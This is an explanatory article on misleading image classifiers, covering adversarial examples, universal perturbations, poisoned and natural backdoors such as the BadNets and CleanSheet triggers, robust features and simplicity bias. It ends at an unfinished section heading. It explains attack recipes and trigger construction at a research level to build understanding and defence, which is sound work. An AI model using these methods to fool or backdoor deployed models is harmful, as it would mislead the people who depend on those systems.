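# How robust features learned from clean data can be used to mislead neural networks

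## What does it take to mislead a model without touching its training?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "elephant", "bus" or "teapot". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. In 2013, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two research groups independently found ways to compute small changes to an input that make such a network return the wrong label. Backdoor attacks followed in 2017, in which someone tampers with training to plant a signal that produces a wrong label on demand. Like a planted backdoor, a natural backdoor is a signal that produces a chosen wrong label, but it is a fixed signal that works on a network nobody tampered with. It works because training on honest data left the network responsive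 to it.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail is therefore 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into one raw score per class, called a logit. In the simplest design, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer, so early layers can respond to edges and patches of colour and later layers can combine those into shapes. A feature is any property of the input that the network turns into a number and uses as evidence for a class.

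The classifier picks the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. In an example from Stanford CS231n's lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025), a picture of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for "cat" and logits of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly picks the second class.

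Training corrects the network's errors. A loss function turns the error into a number, here −log(0.13) = 2.04, which would be zero if "cat" had a probability of 1. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss across the training pictures. The loss depends only on the probability of the right label, so a network that recognises elephants by their trunks can have the same loss as one that recognises them by the dry grass behind them.

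### Three ways to force an error

The calculus that tells the training algorithm how to change the weights also tells an attacker how to change the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, keep only the sign, and move every value by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that makes the loss worse:

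x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The result is an adversarial example, a picture altered by a change made for that one input. In the best-known demonstration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, an unnoticeable change switches the model's label from "panda" to "gibbon". An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, called the target class, replaces y with that class in the loss and changes the picture in the direction that lowers the loss.

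Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small perturbation works because many small changes add up. If a logit is a weighted sum of n numbers, with weights of average size m, then moving every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with their ε of 0.007 the logit rises by about a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size barely moves the logit, because its effects mostly cancel.

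The panda's perturbation was calculated for that one picture, so an attacker has to calculate a new one for each new picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern v that is nearly invisible but changes the label of most pictures when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds to v the smallest change that carries the picture across the boundary into another class, then shrinks v back to the permitted size. Using 10,000 pictures and changing no pixel value by more than 10, they found patterns that changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 unseen pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The attacker can't choose the new label, and the pictures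 tend to end up with one of a few dominant labels.

An injected backdoor gives the attacker that choice, but it requires tampering with the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added altered copies of stop-sign pictures to a set of US traffic-sign photographs. Each copy had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign and was labelled "speed limit". The network trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data, so a buyer who tested it on clean pictures would have found nothing wrong. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow square is the trigger, a fixed change that pushes many different inputs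 towards the target class.

The price is that someone has to get at the training.

### The elephant in the corner of the picture

Suppose a network trains on photographs that nobody has tampered with, including some of elephants. Ears, tusks and trunks appear in nearly every elephant picture and almost nowhere else, so the network learns to treat them as strong evidence for "elephant". *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain CleanSheet, a method for building triggers out of clean training data.

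Suppose someone cuts out an elephant's ears and trunk and pastes them, small, into a photograph of a bus. A person would call the result a bus with a bit of elephant stuck on. If the network labels it "elephant", and does the same when the cut-out is pasted into photographs of a teapot, a dog and a street sign, it is responding to the ears and trunk as it does on real elephants. The cut-out is then a trigger, and "elephant" is its target class.

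Working triggers are found by optimisation, and many don't resemble anything in particular. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched a normally trained VGG16 network and found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. The patch made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, to one target class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture. The effect also occurs in text. In a normally trained model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the single word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative.

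Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four conditions: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the altered input gets the target label, the same alteration works on most inputs, and a person would still give the altered input its original label. The last condition rules out changes that make the target label correct, such as pasting an elephant over the entire bus in a picture of a bus. Because a human judge can't be part of an optimisation, they substitute a measured limit, such as the number of pixels changed.

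The definition deliberately doesn't specify a backdoor's origin. A backdoor is injected if somebody tampered with the training data, the code or the weights, and natural if it exists in a clean model. The definition also only narrowly separates natural backdoors from universal perturbations, which must be nearly invisible and have no chosen target, whereas a natural trigger may be clearly visible. A universal perturbation aimed at one class would meet all four conditions, so the distinction in that case is mostly a matter of convention.

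In practice, it still matters whether a backdoor was planted or occurs naturally. Gu and colleagues could choose a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as their trigger, while someone looking for a natural backdoor is limited to patterns the network already responds to. Planted backdoors can also be more secret, at least in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a theoretical paper from 2022, constructs backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, and contrasts them with natural weaknesses, which anyone can potentially exploit. Ordinary poisoning attacks offer much less secrecy. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) produced working alternative triggers for poisoned networks without having the original trigger or the training data.

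Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about how the training data are distributed, a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature by examining the data. In the dataset, a yellow square that always appears with the label "speed limit" is the same kind of pattern as a trunk that always appears with the label "elephant".

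Papers do not all use the term "natural backdoor" in the same way. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses it for backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, with everyday objects as triggers, which the definitions above classify as injected backdoors.

### What each attacker needs

All of these attackers must be able to alter the input when the model is in use. They differ in what else they need.

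| Attack | Tampers with training data, code or weights | Reads the weights | Queries the model | Knows the training data | One change serves many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example, computed on the model | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Adversarial example, found by trial queries | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Universal perturbation, computed on the model | no | yes | no | sample pictures only | yes |
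| Universal perturbation, computed on another model | no | no | no | sample pictures only | yes |
| Injected backdoor | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Natural backdoor, searched for in the model | no | yes | no | sample pictures only | yes |
| Natural backdoor, built from the dataset | no | no | no | at least part | yes |

A natural backdoor has a reusable trigger, like an injected backdoor, but the attacker doesn't interfere with training, just as with an adversarial example. NIST's taxonomy lists backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both training and test data, but a natural backdoor doesn't require control of the training data.

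Several rows depend on a surrogate, a model that an attacker who cannot inspect the target trains or downloads instead. The attacker builds the attack on the surrogate and then tries it on the target. If it works there, the attack transfers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' pattern for the network VGG-19 changed 77.8% of labels on VGG-19 itself and between 53.6% and 73.5% on five other networks. Their pattern for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46% on other networks. Attacks lose some of their effect when they transfer, and the loss varies between networks, which matters a great deal to an attacker who gets one try.

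Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit queries and read the answers. Everything in between is grey-box. Papers often use these terms more loosely. Ge and colleagues call their targets black-box because the attacker never sees the architecture or the weights, but the attacker does know some of the training data, which makes the attack grey-box under NIST's definitions. When comparing results across papers, it helps to check which definition each one uses.

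### What counts as a high success rate

The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. It should be compared with the rate expected by chance, which depends on the number of classes. A model that chose among ten classes with equal probability would pick the target 10% of the time, and with 1,000 classes it would do so 0.1% of the time. An attack success rate of 40% is therefore weak against a model that sorts reviews into two classes, where chance is 50%, but very high against a model with 1,000 classes.

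Papers also calculate success rates differently. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves out pictures that already belong to the target class. Ge and colleagues count every test picture that carries the trigger, including real elephants. With ten equal classes and an accurate model, a trigger that does nothing scores about 10% on Ge and colleagues' count and close to zero on Guo and colleagues'. A trigger that converts half of the non-elephants scores about 55% and 50% respectively. The gap closes as success approaches 100%, so it matters most for middling results. The percentages for universal perturbations count any change of label as a success.

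Any sticker can lower a network's accuracy, whether or not it is a trigger. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on signs and showed them to the honestly trained network, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A fair test of a trigger therefore needs a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place as a control.

### Why an honest supply chain is not enough

Few users train large networks from scratch. Most download a trained one and adapt it, and NIST notes that organisations increasingly work this way. Gu and colleagues sensibly concluded from their own attack that users should get models from providers they trust and check that the model they receive is the one the provider sent.

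That is good advice against an injected backdoor, but it doesn't help against a natural one, because there was no tampering to catch. The VGG16 network with the 22-pixel weak spot came from the official website of PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning library. Its publisher was honest, and as far as anyone knows, no one had tampered with its training data. Tao and colleagues compare this to ordinary software, where a malicious developer can plant a security hole but most holes are mistakes, and an intruder can use either kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting planted backdoors, raises the concern that a detector may flag a clean model as tampered with because of its natural vulnerabilities. An attacker could still exploit those vulnerabilities.

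Public datasets make the attacker's work even easier. Many networks are trained on the same few open collections, especially ImageNet, so the attacker can often download the exact images the victim's network was trained on.

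## What is a robust feature?

An attacker who has the victim's training pictures still has to choose which features to copy. To recognize an elephant in a photograph, a network may use the trunk and the dry grass, but also a photographer's watermark or faint pixel patterns that no person would notice. Researchers call a feature robust if it survives deliberate interference. The term has an exact definition, but some work on triggers uses it to mean something else.

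### Useful, robust and non-robust

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, say "cat" and "dog". They treat each feature as a function f of the picture x, rescaled so that its values across the dataset average zero and have a variance of one. The feature is useful if, for some positive number ρ,

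E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over all pictures. If f tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs, then y · f(x) tends to be positive for both, and its average measures how closely the feature goes with the label. The feature is robustly useful, or robust for short, if for some positive number γ

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes an adversary may make to the picture, and the minimum is the value under the worst change for each individual picture. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust, which means the adversary can wipe out its correlation with the label or reverse it.

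Suppose f is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by at most 0.1. The worst-case average is 0.9, so the feature is robust. A feature with an average of 0.05 is slight evidence for the right answer, but the same adversary can lower that average to −0.05, which makes the feature slight evidence for the wrong answer.

Calling a feature robust therefore requires stating Δ. Papers mostly use one of two limits. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ilyas and colleagues used ℓ2 limits of 0.25 and 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a 32 by 32 pixel color picture, a change of length 0.5 can move all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each, or a single value by half the full scale. A feature that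 depends on one pixel could thus be robust under an ℓ∞ limit of 8 but not under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, while the reverse could be true of a feature that adds up faint traces from every pixel.

Both limits can be changed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right choice of Δ depends on the domain, and they mention rotations, translations and smooth deformations as alternatives.

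The definition of a robust feature applies to functions, such as the trunk score a network calculates from the pixels, rather than to the trunk itself. Changing each pixel by two or three levels leaves the trunk plainly visible, but the network's trunk score may fall sharply. We therefore have to test the network, not just look at the picture, to find out whether it has learned a robust trunk feature.

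*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the formal definition also has a loophole. Adding a dependable trunk score to a brittle score unrelated to the label produces a feature that is useful because of the trunk score and can be non-robust because of the brittle one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such mixtures, but argue that a network trained only on them would fail on new pictures, and their network did not.

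### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a toy model in which a classifier must use non-robust features to be accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

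With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, while a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to get more than 95% accuracy.

If an adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, the strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. Each weak feature's mean moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and their average now has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. Under the definitions above, the strong feature's correlation with the label falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The correlation for the weak features' average, rescaled to a variance of one, falls from 0.95 to −0.95, so this average is more useful than the strong feature but not robust.

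Tsipras and colleagues proved that this traps every classifier, however cleverly someone designs it. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is at most r, then its accuracy against this adversary is at most

r · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and an ordinary error rate of 1%, that is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

After the attack, a typical input has a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones, so it looks exactly like an untouched input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier gets the attacked input right only if it misclassifies untouched inputs like that. They make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error overall can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can therefore get at most a fifth of the typical attacked inputs right. Typical inputs are 95% of the data, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%, and lower if some of its errors fall on other untouched inputs.

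The bound rises to 76% at 4% ordinary error and to 95% at 5%. A classifier can reach that 95% by using only the strong feature.

The conclusion is partly built into the model. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a task on which no classifier is both robust and more than 99% accurate. Classifying real photographs may not be like this, and experiments are needed to find out whether photographs contain anything like the weak features.

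### The training sets of 2019

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They changed the training pictures so that only one kind of feature still predicted the label, then tested what a new network could learn from the changed pictures.

The "robust" training set was built using a robust network, one that had gone through adversarial training. Each step of that training alters the training pictures within a set limit to cause errors, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly. For each training picture x, an unrelated picture from the collection was changed over 1,000 small steps until the robust network's last layer before the logits responded to it much as it did to x. The result was given x's label. Whatever the robust network ignored still came from the unrelated picture, so it should have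 had no connection with the label. The "non-robust" set was made the same way, but with an ordinary network.

Then they trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set and tested them on the original test photographs, with and without an attack.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
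| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, "non-robust" set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The increase from 4.49% to 48.20% came from changing only the pictures and keeping the training procedure the same, so brittleness had to depend at least partly on the data. The pictures in the "non-robust" set tend to resemble the unrelated photographs they started from, so many of the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of real photographs correctly.

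In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues turned each training picture into an adversarial example that an ordinary network assigned to some other class t, then labelled the picture t. To a person, the photographs would look mislabelled. When t was chosen at random, a network trained on this set scored 63.3% on real, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a harsher version, t was always the next class in the list, so the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network still classified 43.7% of test photographs correctly. It put only 16.2% of them in the next class, where most would have gone if it had mainly learned the visible content. The faint changes carried real information about the classes, and the network relied more on that information than on the shapes a person would use.

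### What held up

The basic result held when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the next-class rule.

It also extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five collections of medical images. Networks that had only the non-robust features to learn from reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Restricting networks to robust features through adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so results could differ on full-size hospital scans.

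The 63.3% figure for the random-target set overstates how much a network learns from non-robust features. An adversary aiming at "cat" may also add a faint trace of a robust cat feature, and when the labels are random, even that trace is a usable signal. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple linear classifier on features with mathematically certified robustness. The classifier scored 23.5% with the random-target set, well above chance, and 6.81% with the next-class set, below chance. The 43.7% figure for the next-class set is therefore more reliable. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, and replied that this concern was one of their reasons for building the next-class set.

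Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. When Crawford and colleagues trained on examples of this sort, accuracy on real photographs was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, but they allowed for other causes.

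The "robust" training set has held up worst. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 3 levels (an ℓ∞ limit), but only 2.0% when the limit was 8. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at the limit of 8. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had already found weak robustness using a stronger set of attacks. They concluded that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust, and questioned whether real datasets contain features that stay robust under different training methods.

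That goes further than the evidence. Crawford and colleagues offer a better explanation, that the "robust" set was never purely robust. They trained four sibling networks, identical except for their random starting weights, and checked whether attacks on the original also changed the siblings' outputs. At the limit of 8 levels, about nine in ten successful attacks did so substantially, which suggests that the attacks worked through features the networks shared, not quirks of a single network. When they used the network trained on the "robust" set to generate another set the same way, the brittle features came back and the pictures looked like the "non-robust" ones. One reason may be that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) presents evidence that they are entangled, with robust features built out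 of many non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues' other finding is better supported. They tried the two sets on methods that learn from pictures without labels, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture. On a reduced version of ImageNet, contrastive learning with the "robust" set reached 77.5% of the accuracy it reached with the original pictures, compared with 7.4% for the "non-robust" set. With ordinary labelled training, the figures were 88.0% and 64.5%. Non-robust features seem to be useful mostly to networks that learn from labels, but most classifiers do, so this finding would do little to hinder an attacker.

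### Three meanings of one word

So far, "robust" has meant resistant to bounded changes in pixel values. Ge and colleagues, who developed CleanSheet, use the word differently. They describe a picture as a list of strengths, one per class. The picture's own class has strength 1, which is its robust feature, and the other classes have smaller strengths, which are its non-robust features. They also give background elements as an example of non-robust features. This description involves no adversary and no Δ, and an elephant's trunk counts as robust because it is reliably associated with the elephant class.

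Ge and colleagues find robust features by optimising one trigger against several surrogate networks at once. They reason that the features different networks learn in common are mainly the robust ones.

Under the pixel definition, this reasoning doesn't work. Ilyas and colleagues argue that tiny perturbations transfer between networks because different networks learn similar *non-robust* features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the next-class set. The designs that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. If they are right, every network could share a feature that is still non-robust. It is therefore open to dispute whether CleanSheet's triggers exploit robust or non-robust features, even though Ge and colleagues call them robust.

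In a third sense, which matters to an attacker with a printed sticker, a pattern is robust if it still works when a camera sees it at an angle, in bad light, or from across the road. This also means resisting changes, but very different ones. Turning a picture by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, even though a person would hardly care.

Training a network to resist adversarial changes doesn't guarantee that it will resist other changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken in people's homes from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. All networks do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the adversarially trained ones lost a larger share of their accuracy than ordinary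 ones. ObjectNet changes angles and backgrounds together, so the angles may not be the cause. When Moayeri and colleagues used noise and blur instead, both kinds of network kept about the same share of their accuracy. In Mouton and colleagues' medical images, by contrast, adversarial training helped a great deal against blur, noise and changes of contrast, raising accuracy on altered tissue slides from 24.89% to 45.78%. How much adversarial training helps against other changes seems to depend on the data and the type of change.

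"Robust" is clearest when it only means resistant to bounded pixel changes, with the limit stated. Features that fit the other two meanings can be called "class-defining" and "physically durable." A trunk could be all three, which is probably why the meanings got mixed up.

### Watermarks and backgrounds

A robust feature can be unrelated to what the label means. Spurious features predict the label in a dataset without being part of the label's meaning, and some are very hard to remove.

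In ImageNet, many photographs in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that PyTorch's VGG16 network uses these watermarks to recognise cartons. *Mark My Words* (2023) warns that networks adapted from those trained on ImageNet could also rely on these watermarks.

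A watermark is distinct enough to stay legible when an adversary makes small changes to the image. If its strokes differ from the cardboard by 100 levels, an adversary who may change each value by up to 8 can darken one and lighten the other, but a difference of 84 remains. A network could still detect the watermark in a way that small changes disrupt. Adversarial training discourages this, so networks trained that way provide better evidence of robustness.

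*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) examines such a network by altering pictures until the network assigns them to a chosen class. Pictures altered towards "granny smith", an apple, gained watermark-like text. Of the 1,300 training pictures in that class, 90 carry a watermark, 53 of them from one stock-photo company. Pictures altered towards "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for photos, gained human hands, and pictures altered towards "white shark" gained the bars of a diver's cage.

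Backgrounds are the most common case. Ge and colleagues count them as non-robust, but under the pixel definition they can be among the most robust features in an image because they are large. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much networks depend on backgrounds by cutting out objects and pasting them onto backgrounds from either the same class or random classes. Compared with same-class backgrounds, random ones lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 network by 9.7% and that of a strongly adversarially trained version by 18.9%. Training the network to resist small pixel changes had made it rely more on backgrounds.

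A simple linear model suggests why adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds. An ℓ2 limit caps the total size of the adversary's change to the image. If the network uses only the object, the adversary can concentrate the whole change there, but if the network also uses the background, the adversary has to divide the change between the two. A somewhat unreliable clue becomes worth using because attacking it takes up part of this limited change. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the adversary has nothing to divide, and the network gains from the background only when the background signal is larger in scale than the object's. The experiments roughly fit this model. Nine out of ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks depended on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, compared with five out of ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

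Moayeri and colleagues also planted a spurious feature by tinting most of the pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most of those in the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures carried the same tint.

Adversarial training can also reduce a model's dependence on spurious features, which in images may include the background. In the mathematical model in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), ℓ∞ changes to the training data reduce this dependence when the spurious feature is only moderately correlated with the label. They also reduce it when the correlation is very strong, if the genuine feature is easy enough to learn. The paper's experiments used artificial data with two features, so it is hard to say which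 of these conditions a collection like ImageNet meets.

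## Why does training on clean data produce such features?

In ordinary training, a classifier learns to use features that predict the label because they help lower the loss. It could in principle weigh all the evidence in a picture and give a cautious answer when a bus has a trunk stuck to it, but training doesn't require this. Unaltered photographs rarely contain contradictory evidence, so the classifier gets little practice in handling it.

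### Two steps of training

Consider a classifier that separates elephants (y = +1) from buses (y = −1) using a trunk score x₁ and a grass score x₂. Every elephant has a trunk score of 1 and a grass score of 3, and every bus has −1 and −3. The grass score is larger because grass fills more of the picture. The classifier computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "elephant" if s is positive. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−ys)), each training step changes each weight by

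Δwᵢ = η · average of [ y · xᵢ / (1 + e^(ys)) ]

where η is the step size, here 1. Both weights start at zero, so the denominator is 2 for every picture, and the first step gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5. Every training picture now has ys = 5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.007. The second step adds only 0.007 to the trunk weight and 0.02 to the grass weight. Learning has almost stopped because there is almost no error left to correct.

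An elephant standing on tarmac has a trunk score of 1 and a grass score of −3. Its total after the first training step is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the classifier assigns "bus" a probability of 98%. More training on the same pictures won't help, since every step preserves the 1:3 ratio between the weights. The trunk score alone could have classified every training picture correctly.

This changes if one training picture in ten has the wrong ground, such as an elephant on tarmac or a bus in a field. The first step then gives a trunk weight of 0.5 and a grass weight of 1.2, so the classifier gets those pictures wrong. Their large errors dominate the second step, which raises the trunk weight to 0.61 and cuts the grass weight to 0.96. Eventually the grass weight settles near 0.37 while the trunk weight keeps growing, so the classifier gets elephants on tarmac right.

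### Strong features and overriding features

The need to classify accurately is enough to explain why training on clean data produces strong class features. A network can't tell elephants from buses unless it responds to something that elephants have and buses lack.

It doesn't explain why a trunk should override a bus in plain view. A network with equally strong trunk and wheel detectors could be just as accurate on ordinary photographs. When it detected both, it would split its probability between "elephant" and "bus". Whether a trigger wins depends on how much it moves each logit, and accuracy on ordinary photographs does little to determine that. In the example above, the grass won because its score was three times as large and no training picture contradicted it. To explain overriding in real networks, we need to know which features training favours when several would be sufficient.

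### The simplest feature can crowd out the rest

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how extreme it can get. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. If all positive examples have a value above 0.1 and all negative ones a value below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

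Their main artificial dataset has one simple, single-cut feature and dozens of complex, five-band features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of chosen features among the test examples, which broke those features' link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones at once had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features against one simple one. The complex features weren't too hard to learn, because networks trained without the simple feature used them to reach 100% accuracy.

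Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. ResNet-50 and three other network designs reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. The photographs were informative too, since GoogLeNet classified them alone with 95.4% accuracy. But once a network had trained on the stacked pictures, swapping the photographs made no difference. An attacker could therefore mislead the network by replacing the 0 with a 1 and leaving the car unchanged, because the network never learned to use the car.

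They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one single-cut feature, one three-band feature and many noise values. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the single-cut feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input values.

Relying on one feature makes a network easy to manipulate. If a classifier averages the evidence from d features, an attacker has to change a large share of them, and the ℓ2 length of the necessary change grows with √d, whereas it doesn't grow with d if the classifier uses only one feature. When Shah and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for a DenseNet-121 trained on the stacked pictures, 99.3% of the perturbation was in the digit.

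The networks could also use a simple feature when more reliable complex ones were available. In another test, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex one was always right. The networks still used the simple feature and classified about 95% of test examples correctly.

These datasets are deliberately extreme, and networks trained on real photographs do use objects. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 image models on objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and placed on plain or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points, so the models still relied mostly on the object.

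### Size, data and the training algorithm

Simplicity is only one reason a network may favour a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which it calls availability. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A ResNet-18 network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller shape's. The paper suggests this may be why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the object does.

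Neither feature was always right, so their training data included contradictory examples. Linear classifiers learned from these examples and were nearly unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer with a non-linear function created a bias towards the more available feature, and adding more layers increased it. Contradictory pictures therefore correct a linear classifier, like the one with the grass and the trunk, more reliably than they correct a deep network.

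More data can help a network learn an accurate rule instead of a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per picture. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut, it gives the shorter description after about 3,500 pictures. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But if the shortcut is never wrong in the training data, it needs no corrections, so the more complex rule never gives the shorter description, however many pictures there are.

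The training algorithm also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, is less prone to simplicity bias and learns more varied features. But simplicity bias can also help, as Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They added one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the label. Stochastic gradient descent (the standard form, which uses a few training examples per step) learned the features one after another, starting with the strongest, while Muon, a newer and faster algorithm, learned them together. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied more on the digit, and its simplicity bias helped. As the pixel got brighter, it became the stronger feature, and Muon did better. Changing the algorithm can therefore change which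 feature dominates even when the data stay the same, but whether a given trigger still works after such a change has to be tested.

### What gradient descent finds when many networks fit

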